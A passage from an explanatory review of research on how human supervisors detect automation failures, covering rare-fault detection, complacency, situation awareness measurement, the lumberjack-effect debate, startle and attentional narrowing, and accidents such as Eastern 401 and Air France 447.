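| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The supervisor's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. At a fault rate of 1%, the odds against a fault are 99 to 1. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the criterion returns to neutral.

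If 100 of 10,000 cases are faults and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best observer makes about 95 errors, nearly all of them misses. Answering "no fault" every time without looking would produce 100 errors, so watching helps very little. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best observer catches 84 of the faults but also raises about 1,570 false alarms, nearly 19 for each fault caught. An organisation that wants its supervisors to catch rare faults has to tolerate many false alarms or find a way to raise d′.

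Wolfe's observers missed 30% of the tools when tools appeared on 1% of displays, and they may have adjusted to rarity less than the formula recommends. When tools were common, they missed 7%. If they also gave false alarms on 7% of the displays without a tool, their d′ was about 3. The best observer with that d′ would miss slightly more than half of the tools at 1%, if misses and false alarms were equally bad. With a lower false-alarm rate, the gap between that figure and the observed 30% would shrink or even reverse. Even so, 30% would be far too many if a missed tool were a disaster.

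People seem to give more weight to how often a target appears than to how serious it would be to miss it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned a bigger reward than others. But when one target earned a bigger reward and another appeared more often, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. Telling supervisors that a miss would be serious may therefore help less than the formula suggests.

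A shifted criterion is also only part of the explanation. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both hits and false alarms fall when targets become rare, which fits a shift in criterion. But searchers also look at fewer objects in each image, and people won't report an object they never looked at, however low their criterion. Haste accounts for some misses too. In one experiment, observers who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, so they had probably seen the target just after answering.

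Expertise does not reliably keep people from missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this problem in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and in drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices. Its task was fairly easy and people made few errors of any kind, so the low-prevalence effect may depend on a search hard enough that people are tempted to stop early.

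Whether people notice a fault depends on how often that particular kind of fault occurs, as well as on how often anything goes wrong. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials of a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the study, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor can therefore be good at catching familiar faults and still be very likely to miss an unfamiliar one. The Royal Majesty's crew, who recognised "chopping" at once but missed the dead-reckoning codes for more than a day, fit this pattern well. The game's players had nothing at stake, though, so 27% is a poor guide to how professionals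 would do.

### Looking without seeing

Some people miss a target because they stop searching before they look at it, while others look at it and still miss it. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The scenario included events designed to test how well the pilots understood the automation. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and height far more than they watched the display showing which mode the automation was in. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. At other times they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

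A crew could have failed to react to the word RETARD on the Turkish Airlines displays because their attention was elsewhere or because they did not know what the mode would do. When a pilot looks at a mode and does not react, an eye tracker cannot distinguish between these causes, because it records only where the eyes point. Sarter and colleagues found that gaps in knowledge contributed, as did displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to follow. Better training might fill the gaps in knowledge, but it would help less when a pilot's attention was elsewhere.

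Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes both complacency and automation bias to reduced attention. On their account, supervisors pay less attention to the raw readings because the automation has been reliable, because other tasks are pressing, or because they tend by temperament to trust machines. They may look less often, or look just as often but take in less. As a result, they miss failures that come without a warning and follow wrong advice because they haven't taken in the evidence against it. Attention falls further during uneventful periods and recovers when the supervisor notices a failure.

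The review includes evidence that looking at gauges is not enough to monitor them well. In a 1997 experiment, Duley, Westerman and colleagues moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, on top of the tracking task, so that people were always looking at them. People still monitored the gauges badly when the automation's reliability was constant. The review also finds complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners, and concludes that simple practice does not remove complacency.

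This account is compatible with Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, who treat missing advice and wrong advice as separate problems, since two problems can share a cause. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any miss, because even a supervisor who looked can be said to have lacked attention in some other way. To test it, researchers need a measure of attention that does not depend on whether the person caught the failure.

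### When is it a mistake not to check?

Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the more basic objection that a miss alone does not prove complacency. A supervisor with several things to watch cannot look at them all constantly, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To prove complacency, they argued, a researcher has to show that the supervisor checked less often than an optimal observer would have.

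The objection is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a supervisor checks a system every T hours. Each check costs k, failures begin at a rate of λ per hour, and a failure costs w for every hour that it goes unnoticed. On average a failure begins halfway between two checks, so

cost per hour = k/T + λ × w × T/2

best interval T = √[ 2k/(λ × w) ]

Suppose a check takes one minute, the system fails once in 1,000 hours, and each hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work. The best interval between checks is then two hours, or 20 hours if failures are 100 times rarer. A supervisor who followed the two-hour schedule perfectly would still miss 11 out of 12 faults that were visible for only ten minutes, and nobody could fairly call that supervisor complacent. But a two-hour schedule would be negligent if the harm per hour were 100 times greater, because the best interval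 would then be 12 minutes.

To show that people are complacent, researchers would need to record when they look, using eye tracking or a display that hides each reading until somebody opens it. Researchers would also have to tell people in advance how heavily failures, checks and neglected tasks would count against them, and give them enough experience to learn the failure rate. Then researchers could compute the best rate of checking and see whether people fell short of it. They could also raise the failure rate or the stakes midway and see whether people checked more.

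The experiments of the early 1990s do not meet this standard. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants that the gauges would be automated, so they should focus on the other two tasks but also catch whatever the automation missed. If participants missed a malfunction, it corrected itself after ten seconds. Under those conditions, checking the gauges only occasionally could have been reasonable.

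The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, because both had the same instructions and the same average number of failures. Someone who agrees with Moray and Inagaki could reply that changing reliability is itself a good reason to check more often. That reply works less well for the last 20 minutes, when the computer detected no malfunctions and the constant group still detected fewer than the other group. But people who seldom check will also be slow to notice that something has changed.

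*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by measuring how efficiently people divided their attention in this kind of flight simulation. In the model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied it to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. The paper concludes that this is inconsistent with complacency, presumably because complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable machine. The improvement is evidence against complacency, but these people had also departed from the best strategy, and Moray and Inagaki's test depends on that kind of departure. It would count as complacency only if they were inefficient because they looked too seldom, and people can also be inefficient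 because they look at the wrong moments.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured checking directly, before any miss had occurred, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid diagnosed faults, and participants could open the system's readings to verify each diagnosis before acting on it. On average, people opened fewer readings than a full check required. This result doesn't show whether a full check was worth the time, which depends on how often the aid was wrong and how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

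## How much does watching instead of doing reduce situation awareness?

Counting the readings people open doesn't measure how well they understand the process. A person might look at everything a machine displays and still understand the process less well than someone running it by hand. Researchers therefore have to measure situation awareness separately from both what people look at and how well they perform, and each of the main methods for doing this misses something.

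### Measuring what a person knows

The best-known method of measuring situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, hides the displays and asks the person about the situation. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, Kaber's 2000 report to NASA, describes a version for airline pilots with about 45 questions: 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's heading or altitude. The flight then resumes from the same point. The score is the percentage of answers that match the state of the simulator at the freeze.

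With the displays hidden, the person has to answer from memory, so a pilot who had forgotten a reading but knew exactly where to find it would be marked wrong. The questions can also alert the person to a silent failure. If someone had asked the Royal Majesty's officers whether the GPS receiver had a satellite fix, they would probably have gone to look and discovered the failure. Asking for the ship's position would have shown the questioner that the officers were wrong without alerting the officers themselves.

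In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on and the simulation keeps running. The person says when they are ready for a question, and the experimenter times the answer. A quick answer suggests that the person knew it or knew where to look, but a slow one may only mean that they were busy. People tend to accept questions in quieter moments, so SPAM can miss the moments when awareness is worst. Answering the questions also adds a task.

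The cheapest method is to ask people to rate themselves. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, they rate their understanding, the demands on their attention and the attention they had to give. The score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

An officer on a quiet watch who rates understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 2 and supply at 4 scores 8. An officer steering through traffic who rates understanding, demand and supply all at 6 scores 6. The formula gives an easy watch a higher score even if the watcher is no better informed. A more basic problem is that people cannot lower their ratings for something they don't know they have missed. The Royal Majesty's second officer would presumably have rated his understanding highly for most of his watch.

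Self-ratings of situation awareness diverge from objective scores. Endsley published a meta-analysis of that divergence in 2020 and another in 2021 that compared SAGAT with SPAM. Her company, SA Technologies, developed the SAGAT software for airline pilots, so it would be good for researchers with no stake in the method to repeat both comparisons.

### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris used questions of this kind to test whether handing over a decision weakens a person's grasp of it. Their participants had to choose routes in a simulated car-navigation task, in some conditions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. There were five levels of automation:

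| Level | Who chose the route |
|---|---|
| Manual control | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, with the system's recommendations |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agreed |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoed its choice |
| Full automation | The system alone |

When the expert system failed, everyone had to decide for themselves. People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually throughout. The delay was longest after full automation and shorter at levels of automation that had left people some part in the decision.

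Situation awareness scores followed the same pattern only for comprehension. People under full automation could report the basic facts about as well as anyone else, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey.

This makes some familiar explanations less likely. If people had stopped looking, as the busy participants in Parasuraman's experiments may have, their perception should have suffered too. Poor feedback is also an unlikely cause, because everyone had the same information available. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people process information less deeply when they only have to follow somebody else's decision. This is consistent with the generation effect, a well-known finding that people remember words better if they have produced them than if they have read them. However, Endsley and Kiris reached their explanation by ruling out others, and no condition in the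 experiment varied the depth of processing on its own.

The experiment also measured how long people took to decide after the failure, not how long they would have taken to notice one. It is therefore better evidence about diagnosis and intervention than about detection.

A later experiment, reported in Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, complicates this result. It divided control into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Assigning these to the person, the computer or both gave ten levels of automation. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the computer handed control to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions.

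While the automation worked, people got through the most targets when the computer only helped to carry out their plans. Help with planning slowed them down, perhaps because it gave them more to consider. After a failure, according to Endsley, people recovered most slowly if they had been queuing tasks, which left them little to do while the computer worked through the list.

More automation did not always reduce awareness, however. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), apparently the fuller report of this experiment, found better awareness when the computer took over selecting an option, probably because people had spare attention and no other task to use it on. Endsley has since argued that this benefit disappears once people have a second task.

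### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments had produced conflicting results, so Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on a later stage. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump.

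The researchers expected more automation to help with routine work but make matters worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls farther.

Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, it calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. In the version that allows for ties,

τ = (C − D) / √[N × (N − T)]

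N is the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher on the outcome, D the number in which it scored lower, and T the number without a significant difference. Endsley and Kiris's five levels make ten pairs, and their experiment's score was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and awareness. The formula gives −7/√(10 × 7), or −0.84, if the more automated condition scored lower in seven pairs and the other three were ties.

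| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Rose | No clear change | Fell | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |

The routine benefit is well supported, but the losses are less certain. The fall in performance after a breakdown and the fall in awareness were both significant at the usual 5% level on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, but neither would have been on a two-sided test. Using a one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had made the prediction beforehand.

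Tau also does not measure how much awareness people lose. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 if the more automated group did significantly worse, whether the difference was small or large. A real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as zero. The averages show how consistently the experiments found differences in the same direction, so they can support a claim that awareness tends to fall, but not that it falls by a specific amount, such as a third.

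According to the meta-analysis, the loss is steepest when automation goes from interpreting information to choosing what to do. Six experiments covered that step, and their average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Designers would most like to use this finding, because it could help them decide where to stop automating, but it rests on little data. The meta-analysis's table gives a result for performance after a breakdown in only two of the six experiments. Both were by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis.

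Endsley and Kiris suggested that a middle level of automation might be the best compromise. The meta-analysis found no safe level, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. It recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control would matter.

The evidence also has a gap for silent failures. Performance after a breakdown meant performance once the automation had stopped completely and the person had to do the job by hand, which doesn't happen when nobody notices the failure.

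### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Students were the participants in 14 of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results are therefore a poor guide to complex workplaces. They looked separately at the four experiments with other participants and found no consistent pattern. With more automation, airline pilots performed routine tasks better and military personnel performed them worse, while the other two experiments showed no effect. They add that removing these four experiments would presumably make the meta-analysis better at predicting performance on tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

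About twenty years of their own research in realistic simulators of industrial plants had not made them more confident in the model, and they called a 2018 talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their main test. Eight teams of three experienced nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Each team worked at four levels of automation, which differed in how much of a written procedure a computer carried out for them. Every scenario included a valve fault.

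Performance did not differ significantly between the levels of automation. In what appears to be the same experiment, situation awareness rose as automation increased, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30. The level of automation therefore accounted for 30% of the variation not explained by other factors, which is usually considered a large effect.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment could not have settled the matter. They objected that it used a small sample and an unvalidated measure of awareness, and that it did not compare routine with abnormal conditions. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' own ratings, which were strongly negative about high automation. Finally, they said the failure was in the valve rather than in the automation.

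In a separate reply, Endsley accepts all of these points except the last. She argues that automation often fails because something outside it has gone wrong, as the Turkish Airlines autothrottle did. She adds that after the first scenario the operators can hardly have been surprised by another valve fault. Kaber's project had run into the same difficulty. It planned to have private pilots fly a re-creation of the Cali crash, but airline pilots would have recognised it, so they needed a different scenario.

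The objection about sample size is strong for performance. If two levels of automation really differed by half a standard deviation of the difference between each team's two scores, an ordinary test with eight teams would detect this less than a quarter of the time. The difference would need to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detection. So finding no effect on performance is weak evidence that there was none.

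The experiment did find a rise in awareness, so its sample size does not explain that result away. The result depends on a questionnaire in which the operators rated the importance of eight plant readings at the end of each scenario. By then they may have worked out what had happened, so their answers don't necessarily show what they knew when the valve failed. The operators also had no competing task, and the automation's display may have kept them well informed. A presentation hosted by NASA describes that kind of transparency as a remedy for the lumberjack effect, although the 2014 meta-analysis tested for an effect of display design and found none.

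The critics' evidence about professionals is little better. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists five experiments with non-students, but it gives no result for performance after a breakdown for four of them, including their own. The exception is a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, in which 20 air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. Endsley reads it as support for the lumberjack effect. The controllers did better with the aid in normal conditions. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than without it, though that difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The meta-analysis had recorded the experiment as showing no effect in either case.

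As further evidence, Endsley classifies 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and attributes 58% of them to pilots who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases prove that experienced professionals can be caught off guard, but they cannot show that more automation makes this more likely, because the list contains no flights on which pilots noticed the problem and dealt with it.

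In 2023 Skraaning and Jamieson went further and argued that researchers defined automation failure too narrowly. In a typical laboratory experiment, the automation stops or gives wrong advice. They listed 13 kinds of failure, including faulty sensors, flawed logic, interactions between automated systems, and misunderstandings between people and machines. Endsley replied that the list mixes causes with effects and that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the 13 kinds.

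She is right that the evidence is missing, but the experiments were too narrow to supply it. Some of the differences probably matter, too. A complete breakdown makes it clear that the operator must take over, whereas on the Turkish Airlines flight everything still appeared to be running despite the false altimeter reading. A theory based mostly on breakdowns could be correct about them and still predict little about silent failures.

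Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that a single scale of automation does not describe real equipment. They cite a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration that found several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

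None of this has much changed how people cite the meta-analysis. Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, cites it for "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and recovery from failure. That description is fair for students in laboratories, and it remains a reasonable guess for professionals.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in 2004, arguing that attributing an accident to loss of situation awareness, or to complacency, often relabels the accident instead of explaining it. An investigator says that a crew missed a warning because they had lost situation awareness, and the evidence for that loss is that they missed the warning. Dekker and Hollnagel called such concepts folk models, which they thought were hard to prove wrong and too easily stretched to cover new cases.

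Some uses of the term are open to this criticism. Endsley told the Royal Aeronautical Society that, in a review of major airlines, problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents involving human error. The figure could hardly have been low, because most people who make a fatal mistake have failed to perceive, understand or foresee something. It therefore mainly restates that these accidents involved human error, and it doesn't show what to change.

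The label "loss of situation awareness" can also make people careless about the details of a case. Kaber and Endsley use the China Airlines 747 as an example of poor awareness, but they say that the pilot did not know an engine had failed and that the autopilot was compensating with the rudder. In fact, the captain knew about the engine, and the autopilot could not move the rudder. Both versions fit the label, so it gave them no reason to notice the mistake. The remedies would differ, because an engine warning would have given this captain no new information.

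Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is a scientific concept supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that the accuracy of a person's situation awareness can be checked against the true state of the world. It is also distinct from performance, since a pilot may understand a situation perfectly and choose badly, or misunderstand it and be lucky. The concept also helps to identify remedies, because a person who lacks information needs different help from one who has too much to do.

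This reply to the charge of circularity works when researchers measure awareness before they know the outcome. A SAGAT score taken before a failure does not depend on how well the person then copes, so it could fail to predict performance. Endsley cites two studies in which people with better awareness took over faster after an automation problem. This correlation isn't circular, though it doesn't prove that awareness made the difference, because able people may do well at both.

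The 2014 meta-analysis separated the two less clearly. Its measures of situation awareness included direct tests such as SAGAT, but also errors in which people missed a failure or followed wrong advice, which it counted as evidence of poor awareness. Experiments that supplied only these errors could not be used in the meta-analysis to show that poor awareness leads people to miss failures, because missed failures were already its measure of poor awareness.

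The criticism that the concept is hard to prove wrong also has some merit. Endsley writes that if awareness did rise with automation in the nuclear simulator, this would be "somewhat consistent" with earlier findings, because the operators had no second task. If the concept can explain both a rise and a fall, its proponents need to state in advance when to expect each. Endsley's explanation more or less does this, and researchers could test it by giving the same operators a second task and questioning them during the scenario.

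Accident investigators can't pause a real ship or aircraft to ask the crew what they know, so they have to infer it from what people did and said. On the Royal Majesty, the location of the receiver and the design of the alarm help explain the grounding. The officers had also lost situation awareness, but that finding wouldn't have shown the owners that the receiver needed to be moved.

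## What does surprise do to attention?

The crew of the Royal Majesty had about five minutes between noticing trouble and running aground. In similar situations, other supervisors have stared at one display while another showed the answer, or apparently failed to hear an alarm that sounded for most of a minute. Investigators often attribute these lapses to surprise or shock, two reactions with different effects.

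### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang. The eyes blink and the muscles tense. The reflex is over in a second or two, although the heart can pound for longer. Surprise is a person's response when what happens differs from what they expected. Lightning in a storm may startle pilots without surprising them, as Inside Science points out, but an autopilot that suddenly switches off can do both.

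Silent failures tend to surprise people without startling them, because the first sign is usually a reading that makes no sense. If an alarm sounds later, it may startle them. Automation surprises pilots fairly often, and these surprises rarely cause harm, so surprise alone cannot explain accidents.

### The search for a new explanation

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model of both reactions. The model starts with the frame, a piece of learned knowledge that links what pilots see to what it means and what to do about it. In cruise, the frame might be "the autopilot is holding our height and speed". Pilots compare what they see with the expectations the frame produces, mostly without effort.

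Pilots pass over a small mismatch. A mismatch large enough to cross a threshold surprises them, and they start to appraise it. This appraisal includes a fast, automatic judgement of danger, which can bring on startle and stress before they know what has happened, and a slower, deliberate search for the cause. If the old frame can't account for the evidence, they have to find another, which is called reframing in the model. The new frame produces new expectations, and the comparison begins again.

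The threshold may explain why some supervisors are never surprised. The Royal Majesty's second officer acknowledged each report of strange lights and carried on, as if none was odd enough to make him doubt that the ship was on track.

Stress interferes with the slow appraisal and with reframing, because both take deliberate effort. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (2023), a stressed pilot may adopt a frame that comes easily to mind because of recent experience but only partly fits, or may lose the old frame without finding a new one. Pilots without a frame do not know which readings matter, so more information can overload them.

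Landman and colleagues built the model from earlier research and illustrated it with accidents, but did not test it. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, have since tested part of it in a simulator. They used rare, hard-to-explain events to cause surprise and sudden, loud or threatening ones to cause startle. Stronger startle went with slower information processing, but not when the researchers compared one scenario with another. Pilots who startle easily may therefore also be slower in emergencies for some other reason.

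### Attentional narrowing

Attentional narrowing occurs when a person concentrates on one source of information and neglects other relevant sources. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook gave the classic explanation in 1959, arguing that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses.

Suppose a task has four relevant cues, and a calm person attends to those and to four irrelevant ones. With mild arousal, the person first stops attending to the irrelevant cues, and performance improves. As arousal increases further, they begin to miss relevant cues, and performance falls. Performance on a task with only one relevant cue should hold up under fairly strong arousal, but supervising an aircraft or a chemical plant involves many relevant cues, so performance should start to fall at lower levels of arousal.

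Some experiments fit this pattern. In 1952 Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin paid people for good performance, and they became better at a central tracking task but worse at noticing signals at the edge of their vision. However, the hypothesis has at least three limits:

- A hard task can narrow attention without any strong emotion, so a narrow scan does not prove that somebody was afraid.
- Emotions differ. Gable and Harmon-Jones reported in 2010 that disgust narrowed attention but sadness broadened it.
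- People drop the cues that seem least relevant to what they think they are doing. If they have misunderstood the situation, the cue they drop may be the one they need.

The third limit matters most for silent failures, because a supervisor who doesn't know that a second system has failed has no reason to keep watching the readings that would reveal the failure.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard was about to land at Miami when the green light for its nose wheel failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes the next six minutes.

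The first officer removed the light's lens assembly, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and twice told the second officer to go below the cockpit and look at the wheel's linkage. An airline maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit later went down to help. The captain had not made sure anyone was watching the instruments.

About 80 seconds after the captain ordered the autopilot engaged, the aircraft jolted slightly downward. The flight recorder did not capture the cause, but the NTSB thought the captain might have accidentally pushed the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A force of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilots was in use, would disengage altitude hold, the function that kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet. The rest of the autopilot would stay on and hold the nose at its current angle, so no disconnection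 warning would appear. One light would go out, and the letters "ALT" would disappear from two panels.

After about 30 seconds, someone corrected the initial 100-foot loss of height. Then one or both pilots reduced the thrust, probably to correct the airspeed without checking the height, and the aircraft began to descend. Neither pilot knew how little pressure on the control wheel was now enough to change the aircraft's attitude, and company policy had kept them from flying in this mode.

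A half-second chime sounded 94 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was 250 feet too low. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. About half a minute before impact, an air traffic controller who had seen an altitude of 900 feet on his radar asked the crew how things were "comin' along out there". He knew that his display sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps, and he was reassured when the crew replied by asking to turn back towards the airport. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later from their injuries. Investigators found that the aircraft's only fault before impact was that both bulbs in the nose-wheel light had burned out.

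Fear is an unlikely explanation, because the missing light was a nuisance that the crew had time to deal with. They were absorbed in this small problem and did not notice a serious one developing. The NTSB also considered whether the captain's brain tumour had reduced his peripheral vision, but his family and colleagues had seen no sign of vision loss, and the NTSB ruled out the tumour as a cause.

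### A robot with its own plans

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) produced a similar narrowing in an experiment and recorded where people looked. In the study, reported in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, participants drove a real ground robot from a closed room, using a joystick and a video picture. They had to bring the robot close enough to a metal target to read a short message on each side.

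While they were doing this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event. The robot switched to automatic control and set off for its base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery", the control mode flashed twice, and the mission status became "Back to base". Everyone had practised this event once during training and knew to let the robot go. But moving the joystick overrode the automation until the person released it, so anyone who wanted to finish reading the target could keep steering the robot back.

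In the ordinary version of the task, eight of the 12 participants did so. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but all eight said afterwards they had noticed none of the three changes. With so few people, the true proportion could plausibly be from about 35% to 90%.

For a second group of 11, the screen removed the video for one second and then showed an explanation in its place. All of them understood what had happened, and ten let the robot go home. The other carried on deliberately, believing the robot had enough power left. This suggests that the first group missed the messages because they were watching the video, and would have understood the messages if they had looked at them.

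The same scenario appears in Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, where nine of 13 participants missed the cause. The two papers may share participants, so their counts should not be added together. The 2012 paper compares those who missed the cause with those who noticed it:

| During the battery failure | Missed the cause (9 people) | Noticed it (4 people) |
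|---|---|---|
| Rise in heart rate above rest | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| People who looked at the battery icon | 0 | 4 |

The last row is the most informative. The nine people had about 50 seconds to look at the icon, and none did. This differs from the cases in which pilots looked at a mode display but didn't understand what it meant.

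Because the visual task was no harder than before, Dehais and colleagues take the heart rates as a sign that the conflict was stressful and narrowed attention. But effort could explain much of the difference in heart rate. The people who missed the cause were still struggling to control a robot that drove off whenever they let go of the joystick, while the others had stopped driving. Those who had stopped also had less reason to watch the video, so noticing the failure may have caused some of the difference in where people looked.

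The four who noticed had been looking at more of the screen before the battery failed, and their heart rates had been lower for most of that time. This suggests that the narrow scanning came at least partly before the failure. But the group was too small for a statistical test, and the researchers had grouped people by the outcome they wanted to explain.

### Alarms that people do not hear

The robot's messages were visual, so people could miss them by looking elsewhere. People can hear an alarm wherever they are looking, but the same research group found that busy pilots can fail to notice one. In an experiment published in 2014, 28 private pilots each made two landings in a flight simulator, and an alarm sounded during both. During one landing they also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can be dangerous near the ground. All 28 noticed the alarm in the calm landing,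 but 11 of them (39%) neither reported it nor reacted to it properly in the windshear landing.

The calm landing shows that these pilots could hear the alarm and knew what it meant. Psychologists call failing to notice a sound in this way inattentional deafness. Having heard the alarm before seemed to help, because only three of the 11 who missed the alarm had flown the calm landing first.

But people who don't react to an alarm may still have heard it. In an earlier simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues describe, two of 13 pilots whose displays had changed in a similar way knew that landing was dangerous and landed anyway. The NTSB concluded that the crew of Eastern 401 did not hear the chime, but the recordings show only that nobody mentioned it or acted on it.

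### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether this practice carries over to emergencies that pilots don't expect. Eighteen airline pilots faced three events covered in routine training: a stall, windshear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event once in the form used in training and once in a less predictable form.

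When events were presented as they were in training, the pilots responded correctly and much alike. When the presentation was unfamiliar, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots evidently knew the procedures but had difficulty recognising when to use them. In Landman's terms, routine training had given them practice in using a frame but little in finding one. Even the unexpected events took place in a simulator, where pilots expect something to go wrong, so the experiment may understate the difficulty in a real cockpit.

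### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. Then ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and a warning alerted the pilots. Messages on their screen listed other functions that had stopped working, but none mentioned the blocked probes.

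This timeline, in Universal Time, comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The flying pilot takes over and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
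| By 02:10:50 | The monitoring pilot has pointed out that the aircraft is climbing and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat. The left speed display has been correct again since 02:10:36. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. |
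| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| 02:12:02 | The flying pilot says, "I have no more displays". The thrust is at idle. |
| About 02:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning resumes. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. Nobody survives. |

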